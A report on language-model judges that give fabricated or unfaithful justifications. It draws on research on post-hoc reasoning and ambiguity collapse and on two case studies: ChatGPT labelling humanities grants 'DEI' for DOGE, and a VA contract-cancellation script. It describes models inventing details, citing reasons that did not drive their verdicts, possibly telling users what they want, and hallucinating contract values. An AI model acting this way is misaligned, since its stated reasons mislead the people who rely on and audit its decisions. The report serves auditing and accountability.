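# Fabricated justifications from language models given vague criteria, and whether their decisions can be audited

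## Verdicts, reasons and vague criteria

Organisations use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to judge documents against rules written in ordinary language. A model in this role is a model judge. A user gives it an item, such as a grant application or a social media post, and a criterion, such as "Does this project benefit older residents?" The model returns a verdict ("yes", "no", "violates", "cancel") and usually a justification of a sentence or two. Developers now propose model judges for peer review, student grading, hiring and content moderation (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, 2026).

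When a language model gives a verdict and a reason, readers can ask whether the verdict is right, whether the reason is true of the item, and whether the reason produced the verdict. The answers can differ, and the consequences can be serious. For example, ChatGPT labelled humanities grants "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) for US officials who were choosing which grants to cancel.

### How a model writes a verdict and a reason

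Language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) describes how the model draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the tokens before it. The order of the output therefore matters, because each new token can affect the ones after it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes "predict-then-explain" systems from "explain-then-predict" systems. Write x for the input (the item and the criterion), y for the verdict and z for the justification. The probability of a whole output then splits in one of two ways:

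- verdict first: P(y, z | x) = P(y | x) × P(z | x, y)
- reason first: P(y, z | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

When a model gives its verdict before its explanation, the verdict depends only on the input. The explanation depends on both the input and the verdict, and it cannot have caused the verdict because it was written afterwards. It may still be accurate, since the model may have used the passage it cites to reach the verdict. But the explanation is not evidence that the model did so, because a model that has already written "Yes" will tend to continue with reasons for yes.

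Asking for the reason before the verdict does not always produce better judgments. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two model judges mark answers to medical and scientific questions, with the critique before the verdict, after it, or absent. Verdict-first judges had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, where accuracy meant agreement with the majority of three stronger models. In seven of the eight, their critiques also supported their verdicts more often than reason-first critiques did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to a wrong verdict, which cannot happen when the verdict comes first. But a critique written after a verdict can be expected to fit it, so a good fit gives an auditor little evidence of how the judge reached the verdict.

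The first token does not always give the final verdict either. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied judges that pick the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 models did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On up to 5.5% of pairs, a judge began with the letter of one response but chose the other after giving its reasoning.

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning can influence the verdict, but it need not. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the internal activations of five small models just before the reasoning began. On most tasks the probe predicted the final answer well, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally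 helped most. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two models after each step of maths problems and asked for the answer. It found that the models had worked towards the answer step by step, which is consistent with the logical deduction result.

Researchers also dispute what such probes detect. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, placed a probe just before a model named a wrong candidate in its reasoning. The probe recovered that wrong candidate 97% of the time and the eventual answer 22% of the time, the latter close to chance, so a probe may only be detecting the word about to appear. With a different model, task and probe, the final answer was easier to recover than the wrong candidate. Finding an answer early in the activations is therefore weak evidence of when the model settled on it. When a model gives its reason before its verdict, the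 reason could influence the verdict, but only faithfulness tests, which alter the reason or the input and check whether the verdict changes, can establish whether it did.

### Three kinds of fabricated justification

A fabricated justification rests on an invented detail, on a match that the material does not support, or on a reason that played no part in the verdict. "Fabricated" here does not imply an intention to deceive. To illustrate the three kinds, suppose a town fund supports projects that benefit older residents, and its staff use a model to sort the applications.

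A model can justify its verdict with an invented detail. For example, a local historian proposes a series of evening lectures, and the model answers, "Yes. The project offers pensioners free transport," although the application contains nothing about transport.

*Unsupported match.* For the same application, the model answers, "Yes. The lectures take place in the evening, which benefits older residents." The lectures do take place in the evening, but nothing in the application connects that time with older people.

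The Silver Years Club applies for money for a concert and promises programmes in large print. The model answers, "Yes. The programmes will be in large print." The reason is true and relevant. A clerk then changes the applicant's name to the Elm Street Club, leaves the promise in, and gets "No". She restores the name, deletes the promise, and gets "Yes" again. Changing the name changed the verdict, but removing the promise the model had given as its reason did not.

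An auditor has to check each of these differently. Searching the application exposes the invented transport. For the evening lectures, a reader has to compare the application with the criterion, and readers may disagree if the criterion is loose. Reading won't expose the large-print reason, because the text shows nothing wrong with it, so someone has to run the model again with the input changed.

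Versions of the first two kinds appear in experiments in which researchers push a model towards a wrong answer. Cox and colleagues altered the model's activations while it wrote, then sorted its arguments by whether the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed. Some arguments had false premises. One model, pushed to accept a sentence about sport as plausible, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other arguments had true premises but a conclusion that did not follow. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Therefore I am. I Think* to study decisions about whether to call a software tool. Their coding scheme included a category called "confabulated support" for invented facts, default values or user intentions.

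*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) describes another form of fabricated justification, cherry-picking, which cites the evidence for a forced wrong verdict and omits the evidence against it. Every cited detail may be real, so checking the quotations alone would miss the fault. The models in that experiment do not write from left to right, so the order of verdict and reason does not apply to them in the same way. All of these experiments forced the error, so they show what form a fabricated justification takes but not how often one occurs in ordinary use.

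A verdict can be right while its justification is fabricated. If an appendix places the history lectures in a retirement home, "yes" is correct even though the model invented the free transport. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a real case in which a judge twice preferred the better of two responses, but one of its two rationales described the worse response's mistaken conversion as factually correct.

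In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in one of two answers, asked seven judges to pick the better answer, and checked whether the rationale behind each correct choice named the relevant error or point of comparison. On a hard subset, the share of correct verdicts with such a rationale ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are rough and probably low, because the samples were small (the interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash is 11% to 78%) and the model that graded the rationales sometimes rejected good ones. They still suggest that accuracy on verdicts is a poor guide to the quality of reasons.

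However, an error in a justification does not always invalidate it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 chains of reasoning that contained an error and still reached the correct answer. In only two did the error leave the answer without a valid argument. The other errors were in side remarks, were slips that did not affect the conclusion, or occurred in exploratory steps, and the model later repaired some of these last ones. How much a bad reason matters also depends on what the user wanted. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) points out that rejecting a correct answer because of its faulty rationale is a mistake if the user needed only the answer, but can be proper if the rationale is part of the product. For example, a refused applicant receives the reason as part of the decision.

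### Vague criteria and ambiguous criteria

Loose criteria can be ambiguous or vague. An ambiguous criterion has several distinct, legitimate meanings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of "harmful", which may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague criterion has one meaning but no clear boundary. For example, no particular height marks where "tall" begins, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* entry illustrates with a man of 180 cm. The entry also notes that everyone calls a car a vehicle, but people disagree about whether an elevator is one, and the same person may answer differently on different days.

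The encyclopaedia treats the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity" for both. This report separates the two because they call for different remedies. A definition can remove ambiguity. If the policy defines "harmful" as emotionally harmful, the other meanings no longer apply. But that definition does not specify how much distress is enough, so it is still unclear whether a borderline post counts as harmful.

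Ambiguity and vagueness also create different problems for a justification. Under an ambiguous criterion, a reason may be sound on one meaning and irrelevant on another, so a reader cannot judge it without knowing which meaning the model applied. Under a vague criterion, a borderline item has no settled answer, so a plain "yes, because" implies a boundary that isn't in the criterion. The honest output would be to abstain or to explain why the item could be judged either way.

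### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues coined "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model produces a single interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the deliberation and dispute through which people ordinarily settle what terms mean. They exclude terms with one plainly correct sense in context.

Their legal example is *Snell*, a US insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom put the question to a language model, which answered yes or no depending on the prompt and gave a tidy explanation. "Landscaping" can mean making land look better, maintaining its natural features or altering an environment, and the dispute depended on which meaning applied. The model's explanation may be accurate about the trampoline and consistent with the meaning it used, but it omits that other meanings were available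 and that the choice among them largely determined the answer.

People and institutions also settle meanings all the time, so why single out models? Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons:

1. Models are cheap and always available, so a great many questions pass through the same system, and any leaning in how it resolves a term operates at scale.
2. People often treat a model's output as *the* answer, whereas they are perhaps more likely to take another person's answer as something to think about or argue with.
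3. Institutions usually settle meanings through recognisable procedures, with traceable reasoning and identifiable authors, and others can contest or appeal the result. A model's choice typically comes without those safeguards.

The point about how people treat answers is the most speculative, and the paper presents it tentatively. The point about procedure is the most relevant to auditing. It applies to the institution as much as to the model, since an agency could publish its interpretation of a term before running any model.

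They also describe a "loss of residuals", which applies to vague criteria as well. When a model must answer "yes" or "no", the answer does not show that an item was borderline. Agreement between models does not help, because if every model resolved a contested term the same way, the choice would only be harder to notice. Still, they concede that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful. Their argument is conceptual and does not measure how often the harm occurs.

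A model may also have no alternatives to report. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes all the valid answers to a question from those a given model can produce. A model that can produce only one valid answer will give no sign that there are others.

### People change their criteria too

Comparing models with an ideal human assessor would be unfair. *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports how sixty psychology students sorted the same 132 items twice, about a month apart. The students decided, for example, whether chess belongs to Sports and which objects belong to Things You Rescue from a Burning House. Most items were chosen to be borderline.

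The students changed their answers on 16% of the questions about ordinary categories and on 19% of those about made-to-order categories such as the burning house. Only eight items got the same answer both times from every student, all of them clear members such as goldfish, tennis and hammer.

Verheyen and colleagues then asked what had changed. A student might apply the same standard more strictly the second time, which they call degree vagueness. Or the student might switch standards, for example by first counting chess as a sport because it is competitive, then rejecting it because it takes little physical effort. They call this criterial vagueness, which is close to what Gur-Arieh and colleagues mean by ambiguity. To separate the two, they fitted a statistical model in which each item has a value β for how well it meets a group's standard and each student has a threshold θ. The chance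 of a "yes" rises along an S-shaped curve with β − θ and is one half when β equals θ. Each group has its own β values, so a student whose answers fit one group in the first session and another in the second has probably changed standards.

By this measure, 73% of the students changed standards for at least one of the six categories. Verheyen and colleagues warn that this probably overstates how common switching is, because they chose categories already known to divide people. Within any single category, only 12% to 28% of the inconsistent students changed groups. In two earlier studies with a broader range of categories, participants changed their answers on 12% and 10% of questions.

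Verdicts on borderline items are often unstable, and this is not necessarily an error. A "yes" given without a reason also doesn't show which standard the student or model applied.

### What an auditor needs

A decision is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct it from its records and test whether it was justified. For a model's decision, those records have to include at least five things.

An auditor first needs the exact text that the model received, because a model that was given a two-line summary cannot have relied on page 40 of the application. The auditor also needs the criterion as it was worded in the prompt, with any definitions, since a later and clearer version is a different rule. The record should include the model version and settings such as the degree of randomness in the output. Li and colleagues say their results hold only for the versions they tested, and advise measuring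 again whenever a model changes. The record should also show whether the model could abstain and whether it gave the verdict before or after the reason.

The last item is a reason that someone can test against the material. An auditor can check the application for the promise cited in "Yes: the club promises programmes in large print", whereas "Yes: the project aligns with the needs of older residents" restates the criterion and contains nothing to look up. Reading the application can show whether the first reason is true and relevant, but not whether it produced the verdict. To find that out, the auditor must rerun the same model on the same input with the promise removed, which is possible only if the agency kept the rest of the record.

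## The humanities grants that ChatGPT labelled "DEI"

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. Two officials had used ChatGPT to produce reasons for cancelling many of them. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual grantees sued, and on 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for them in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* quotes the prompt and many of the model's answers, so readers can compare the reasons with the grants.

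### From spreadsheet to cancellation letter

An application to NEH normally goes through peer-review panels, staff recommendations and an advisory council before the chair decides. The agency almost never terminates a grant it has awarded. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of terminations, and in the examples he remembered, the grantee had broken the grant's terms.

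In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A" for its connection with DEI and some related subjects. On 12 March the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut federal spending. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh had reviewed humanities projects before joining the administration.

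Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay", and had sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The next day Wolfson sent the two men the staff spreadsheet. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at its column of short project descriptions, the size of each grant and whether any money was left to pay. They did not open the applications, the reviewers' comments or the projects' websites.

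Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "N/A". He submitted each grant's description to ChatGPT with the same prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI ..."

The criterion in this prompt is ambiguous and vague. It is ambiguous because "DEI" has several meanings, and Fox gave ChatGPT no definition. He admitted he was unsure how the model understood the term. According to Reader Supported News' *The DOGE-ing of the Humanities Is Being Reversed*, he described DEI as "a very broad structure". When a lawyer asked how he decided what counted as a minority, he answered, "Inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender". McMahon, drawing on dictionaries and an earlier case, treated DEI as the view that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable. A study of an ancient Jewish text fits Fox's meaning but need not express the view McMahon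 described.

The criterion is vague because "relate at all" sets no boundary. Most work in the humanities concerns the culture of some group, so a determined reader can connect almost any of it to diversity.

The rest of the prompt made these problems harder to see. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No", so it could not report that a grant was borderline or that the description was too short to judge. It gave its verdict first, so the explanation could not have caused the verdict. The limit of 120 characters, about twenty words, left little room to quote the description and explain which meaning of DEI the model had applied.

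Fox copied the answers word for word into spreadsheets that listed each grant with a "Yes" or "No" and a "DEI Rationale". He combined them with the staff ratings and sent the result to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to terminate.

Even so, McDonald noticed that some of the rationales were poor. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where a rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding", but conceded, "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. The written rationales had helped McDonald find doubtful verdicts, but he had no power to change them.

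The grantees' letters did not include these rationales. Fox sent the cancellation notices from an address outside NEH, under McDonald's name. The version that McMahon reproduced mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT. It told grantees that their projects no longer served the agency's priorities, and that each grant "materially fails to comply with the terms and conditions" of its agreement. DOGE had not examined whether any grantee had broken those terms, so the officials had invented this justification without needing a language model.

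### Four rationales compared with their grants

*How the City Became Plastic* is a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "Yes" and explained that the description "highlights how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics", with effects on waste management and infrastructure codes, then added "#DEI".

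Everything in that explanation is true of the project, but none of it concerns diversity, equity or inclusion, so this is a clear case of an unsupported match. Someone could defend the label by arguing that plastic waste harms poor neighbourhoods most, but that argument appears in neither the answer nor the parts of the description that McMahon quotes. The character limit does not explain the missing link to DEI, because the answer runs to about 175 characters, well over the limit.

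The flap books are a less clear case. They have paper parts that readers can lift, and a University of Minnesota project proposed to digitise some from a medical history library so that users could still work the flaps on screen. ChatGPT said the project addressed a gap in digitisation practice, "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". The gap is real, since ordinary scanning does not preserve moving parts. But "inclusivity" here can only mean including another kind of book, whereas the "inclusion" in DEI is about people. Nothing in the description, as McMahon quotes it, connects the two senses. If "inclusivity" meant that the project aimed to include more people, ChatGPT also invented an aim. McDonald testified that the rationale "mischaracterizes the grant".

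A third project would have recovered damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, which are not part of the Hebrew Bible, by photographing them under different wavelengths of light. The description promised "important insight into Jewish thought from two thousand years ago". McMahon reports that the rationale was a single sentence linking the project to Jewish thought, which the model treated as aligned with DEI goals. The project does concern Jewish thought, so the model did not invent its evidence. That evidence supports a "Yes" if any study of a minority's religion or culture relates to DEI, but not if DEI means a policy or a viewpoint about inclusion. The model's answer is best described as a very broad reading, and as an example of ambiguity collapse, because it does not show that the model had chosen between meanings.

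The strongest "Yes" of the four was for a plan to digitise mid-twentieth-century African-American newspapers from Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. ChatGPT's reason was that the project "contributes to inclusivity by preserving and sharing underrepresented voices". That is a reasonable description of the work, and the answer is hard to call wrong when the question is as broad as "relate at all". McDonald nevertheless testified that the grant did not implicate DEI. His answer could differ from ChatGPT's because of what he counts as DEI, even if the facts about the newspapers are not in dispute.

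The newspapers also show why a defensible answer can be a bad basis for a decision. The law that created NEH directs it to support work that reflects "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including the culture of minority communities. A model that applied Fox's criterion perfectly would have flagged many of the projects Congress had told the agency to fund.

Other answers similarly paired a real feature of the project with an assertion that it promoted inclusion. For recordings of Boston Pops concerts, the feature was "valuable cultural heritage". For a museum of decorative metalwork, it was education about the history of the craft. For a medical humanities course at Georgetown University, it was enhancing the well-being of students preparing for careers in health care. A whaling museum may have been labelled DEI simply because the description promised an "inclusive"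 exhibition. An auditor can check whether each project has the feature, but the claim that the feature promotes inclusion only restates the criterion.

McMahon chose her examples to illustrate legal points, so they do not establish how common such rationales were. She refers to "countless" grants with no discernible connection to DEI, and to "hundreds of instances" in which the rationale rested only on a trait such as race or gender, but she did not classify the whole spreadsheet.

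### Whether the stated reasons produced the answers

Reading the rationales cannot show whether they produced the verdicts, but McMahon describes two similar grants that received different answers, which offers a clue.

Both projects organised discussions about veterans and war. One would have explored the experiences of Chinese American veterans from the Second World War to Afghanistan. ChatGPT answered "Yes", saying that the project aimed to recognise the contributions of Chinese American veterans. The other brought together veterans, serving soldiers and residents of West Texas to discuss war literature. ChatGPT answered "No", with the reason "This initiative focuses on veterans."

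The reason given for the "No" cannot be complete, since the first project also focused on veterans. McMahon concluded that the veterans' ethnicity made the difference. That is the most natural reading, and it suggests that the reason for the "Yes" may have been faithful, because the model mentioned Chinese Americans and their presence may well have determined the answer. But the descriptions also differed in other ways, such as the activities they proposed. A proper test would remove only the words "Chinese American" from the first description and run it again several times. McMahon does not report that anyone did this.

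She also suggested why the rationales were weak. It would "hardly be surprising", she wrote, if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them to satisfy "the user's perceived demand". She cited as evidence the lack of reasoning in so many of the answers.

This inference is untested, and the answers could have other explanations. A model given an undefined term, a very low threshold and a choice of two answers could produce the same weak reasons without inferring what the user wanted. The prompt asked for a factual response and did not mention cancelling grants. The West Texas answer also shows that the model did not always say "Yes".

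The suggestion also depends on whether Fox put all the descriptions into one long conversation, which McMahon does not say. If he did, ChatGPT might have inferred a purpose from the many earlier requests, but if he opened a new conversation for each description, it probably had no earlier requests to draw on. One way to test the idea would be to submit the same descriptions with a neutral question, then with a question that hints at the opposite wish, and count how many answers change.

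### What the numbers refer to

Several different counts appear in the opinion, and reports of the case have confused some of them.

| Count | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 1,295 | Biden-era grants on a list that Cavanaugh sent to McDonald on 12 March 2025 |
| 1,162 | Spreadsheet rows that McMahon cites for the ChatGPT prompt |
| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's "to cancel" lists |
| 1,057 | Grants that DOGE marked as DEI and then cancelled |
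| About 40 | Biden-era grants that DOGE spared |

According to devtake's *A judge killed DOGE's grant purge*, the two officials used ChatGPT to flag 97% of NEH grants as DEI. McMahon gives no such figure. It probably comes from the share of grants that DOGE decided to cancel, which was 1,477 out of roughly 1,517, or about 97%. But the 1,477 include grants that DOGE cancelled without marking them as DEI, so 97% cannot be the rate at which ChatGPT answered "Yes".

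The opinion does not contain enough information to calculate that rate, so someone would have to count ChatGPT's answers in the spreadsheet. Dividing 1,057 by 1,162 to get 91% would also be a mistake, because the 1,057 grants come from the final list, which combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings. McMahon is also not entirely consistent about which grants went through ChatGPT. In one passage she describes a search among those that staff had rated "N/A", and elsewhere she writes that Fox submitted each description in the spreadsheet.

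The counts do help show how much the DEI label mattered to the final decision. Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the "keep" list, so the label was enough to end a grant. But DOGE also listed about 420 grants for cancellation without the label (1,477 minus 1,057). Only about 40 grants survived, so fewer than one in ten of the unlabelled grants did. These figures are approximate because they come from separate lists.

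McMahon found that DOGE also wanted to cancel grants because the Biden administration had awarded them. McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate". It is therefore quite possible that many of the 1,057 grants would have lost their funding even if ChatGPT had answered "No". McMahon nevertheless found that DOGE cancelled those grants because of the DEI label "and that basis alone". Both can be true, because officials can act for one reason while having another that would have led them to the same decision.

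### How the prompt came to light

The prompt is public because the plaintiffs obtained it through the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents and presented them as the complete record of the decision. They contained no criteria for choosing grants and no sign that anyone had used ChatGPT. McMahon ordered the government to complete the record, and it produced about 3,700 more documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath.

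The spreadsheets preserved the descriptions that ChatGPT received, the wording of the criterion and the answers, which is more than many audits have to work with. But McMahon's account omits the version of ChatGPT and its settings, so an auditor who reran the prompt today could not be sure of testing the same system.

### The government's defence and the court's answer

The government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination in the classifications. Fox had used the tool only to bring out context in the grant descriptions, and he testified that its answers were an "intermediary step".

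This could have been a good defence if Fox had used ChatGPT to sort the grants, then reviewed each one and decided for himself. McMahon looked for evidence that he had. Neither Fox nor the government could identify a single grant for which he had read ChatGPT's rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. She concluded that DOGE had adopted the rationales "wholesale".

A careful reviewer might happen to agree with every answer, so a lack of disagreement does not always prove a lack of review. Fox defended some of the answers in his testimony, agreeing that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race." But it is hard to believe that anyone who had checked the rationales for the plastics history or the Georgetown course would have let all of them stand.

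McMahon also rejected the idea that the model and the government were separate actors. DOGE chose the tool, wrote the prompt, set the criterion and used the answers to end grants. She compared the defence to that of a lawyer who files a brief with invented case citations and blames ChatGPT. She held that when the government adopts a model's classifications as part of an official action, they become the government's own under the Constitution. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the officials understood how the model reached its answers.

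### The grounds of the ruling

McMahon did not rule that the government may not use AI to review grants. She gave three grounds, and each would apply if Fox had written every rationale himself:

1. DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants. Congress gave authority over NEH's funding to its chair, and McMahon found that Fox and Cavanaugh had made the decisions in his place.
2. The cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. NEH grants support private expression, and the government may not withdraw such support because it dislikes the viewpoint. It also may not do so because it associates the grants with a previous administration.
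3. The cancellations violated the guarantee of equal protection in the Fifth Amendment, because DOGE had used race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected traits to select grants.

The quality of ChatGPT's answers played a limited part in this reasoning. The absurd rationales helped show that nobody had reviewed the grants on their merits, but McMahon wrote of the DEI label that "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct." The First Amendment problem was that DOGE had cancelled grants for their perceived viewpoint, and a more accurate model would only have identified that viewpoint more reliably.

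The ruling also leaves open whether a sentence from ChatGPT can be an adequate reason for an agency's decision, which is the question closest to the subject of fabricated justifications. Some of the plaintiffs had argued that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts use to review whether an agency has given a reasoned explanation. McMahon did not decide that claim. Recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear it, and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), from the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, describes the judgment as a victory "on all counts", which overlooks the undecided claim.

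*Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, by the law firm Feldesman, calls the decision an important precedent that the use of AI does not excuse unconstitutional conduct, and suggests that it could guide challenges to similar grant reviews. Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive, but one district court's decision does not bind them.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices and to inform every affected grantee of the ruling. She also barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. Her order did not require the government to pay the money immediately, and a grantee who wants to enforce payment might have to bring a separate claim in another court. According to PBS News' *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, it was unclear on the evening of the ruling whether the government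 planned to appeal.

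## The veterans' contracts marked for cancellation

In March 2025, while DOGE officials were sorting humanities grants, another DOGE recruit, Sahil Lavingia, used a language model to look for contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. Lavingia was a software engineer with no background in health care or government. VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and pays private companies for work ranging from nursing-home care to internet access. Lavingia's script labelled contracts "munchable", meaning that VA could cancel them, or "not munchable", and flagged more than 2,000 as munchable.

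The investigative newsroom ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the flagged contracts from a source and asked half a dozen specialists in AI and procurement to examine them. The results came from at least some of the script's first runs, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), so later runs may have differed.

Justin Fox had asked ChatGPT one short question about each grant. Lavingia gave his model a long set of rules with levels, examples and exceptions, and it still produced reasons that the contracts did not support.

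### Two passes over the same opening pages

In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. VA had about 76,000 contracts by its press secretary's count and more than 90,000 by Lavingia's. In *DOGE Days*, Lavingia describes the existing review method as finding each contract's PDF, contacting the people responsible and working out whether VA needed the contract. He finished the first version of his script on his second day in the job, using AI to help write the code.

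The script sent each contract to an OpenAI model twice, each time including only the first 10,000 characters. ProPublica puts that at about 2,500 words, but at six characters a word, including the space, it is closer to 1,700. By either estimate, the model received only the first few pages, which in a government contract contain mostly summary information.

The extraction pass collected ten facts, including the contract number, the vendor, a description of the work and the total value. Lavingia told the model to write "Not found" for anything it could not find.

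In the verdict pass, the model then had to decide whether the contract was munchable. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints ProPublica's analysis with long extracts from the prompts, which show that this pass used the same 10,000 characters. Nothing in the extracts passes on the facts from the extraction pass. The model could answer "Not found" for the vendor's name, but the extracts contain no equivalent for the verdict on whether VA should cancel the contract. It could answer "N/A" only for a modification, a document that amends an existing contract.

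Before both passes, the model received standing instructions, called a system prompt. They described in-house work and "soft services" as munchable, and told the model to be "more aggressive" about terminating umbrella contracts, under which an agency orders goods or services as needed. The model therefore had instructions about cancellation even when it was only supposed to be collecting facts. Experts told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions can confuse a model, but ProPublica does not report any test of whether these did.

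### What the rules left open

Lavingia's main criterion ranked contracts by their distance from patient care. He told the model to spare Level 0, which was direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, and Level 1, which was necessary consultants whose work VA could not bring in-house. Level 2 and above covered anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care", which the model was to label "munchable", meaning it could be cancelled. A separate rule made a contract munchable if VA's own employees could easily do the work.

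Several of the deciding terms had no definition or only a partial one:

| Wording in the prompt | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "core medical/benefits" | Which services are core |
| "Necessary consultants" | What they must be necessary for |
| "Multiple layers removed" | What counts as a layer |
| "easily be replaced" by in-house staff | Whether VA has such staff or may hire them |
| "proven efficacy" | How much proof a therapy needs |
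| Pricing that "appears reasonable" | Which prices to compare it with |

Some of these terms are vague and could be tightened with a boundary or a worked example. "Veterans care" is also ambiguous, since it can mean medical treatment or everything VA does for veterans, including disability payments and burials. A contract to process disability claims is far from medical treatment, but it is close to the department's purpose if "care" has the broader meaning.

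The scale also combines how close the work is to a patient with whether VA could do it without a contractor. A specialist firm that maintains hospital software might be several steps from any patient but impossible to replace. That would put it at both Level 1 and Level 2, and the prompt had no rule for choosing between them.

Other rules conflicted more directly. Lavingia listed "maintenance of critical medical equipment" as direct patient care, which the model should spare. He also listed "healthcare technology management" as munchable, although hospitals commonly use that name for maintaining medical equipment. A model could accurately quote the prompt to justify either keeping or canceling the same maintenance contract.

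As in the grant review, "DEI" had no definition, but the lack of one mattered less here because the model flagged very few contracts for DEI. Procurement experts thought the opening pages of a contract were unlikely to mention such work.

### "Direct patient care" in nearly every justification

ProPublica found some form of the phrase "direct patient care" in nearly every justification. The model was largely repeating the criterion in Lavingia's prompt, where the phrase defined Level 0 and headed a list of protected services. Similar wording appeared in the system prompt and in the rule about building renovations.

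Lavingia defined direct patient care narrowly, as work such as physical examinations, medical procedures and giving medication, plus the supply and upkeep of some equipment. Most of what a hospital buys from outside companies does not meet that definition, including things no hospital could do without. "This is not direct patient care" therefore cannot explain why VA should cancel one such contract and keep another.

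The model described VA's internet service as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and wrote that VA "could likely" do the work itself. The first claim is defensible because internet service is not itself patient care, but a modern hospital cannot treat many patients without it. ProPublica cites no evidence from the contract for the second claim, and the word "likely" suggests it was a guess.

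The model flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA could do the work in-house, a reason that appeared in about a third of the justifications. Lavingia had supplied a list of tasks he considered easy to bring in-house, including call centres, video production and basic IT support. The model may therefore have been matching contracts to his list without any information about VA's staff. Lavingia acknowledged that a hiring freeze prevented VA from taking people on to do such work.

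The model also used the phrase to flag contracts that the rules should have protected. Lavingia had exempted 17 kinds of audit, inspection and compliance work, including audits of medical billing, but the model flagged many audit and compliance contracts as soft services. In one case it described the work as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing", then flagged it for being administrative and not direct patient care. If that contract was for compliance audits, as ProPublica's account implies, the model's reason was true but irrelevant, because the exemption did not require patient care.

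ProPublica says that the rules about in-house work and distance from care "carried the most weight" in the analysis. It bases this on how often the justifications cited those rules, but only rerunning the analysis without each rule could show how many verdicts depended on it.

### Contracts worth $34 million

The extraction pass valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each. Some were worth as little as $35,000, nearly a thousand times less. Together these values come to about $37 billion, so a quick check of the total should have raised doubts.

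ProPublica calls these values hallucinated, which usually means that a model made them up, but at least two of the causes it describes involve real numbers. Sometimes the script gave the model an outdated version of a contract, and the model reported a misleadingly large amount from it. The fault there lay in the choice of document, and the model may have read it correctly. In other cases the model took the wrong number from the right document, for example when a contract contained several dollar amounts.

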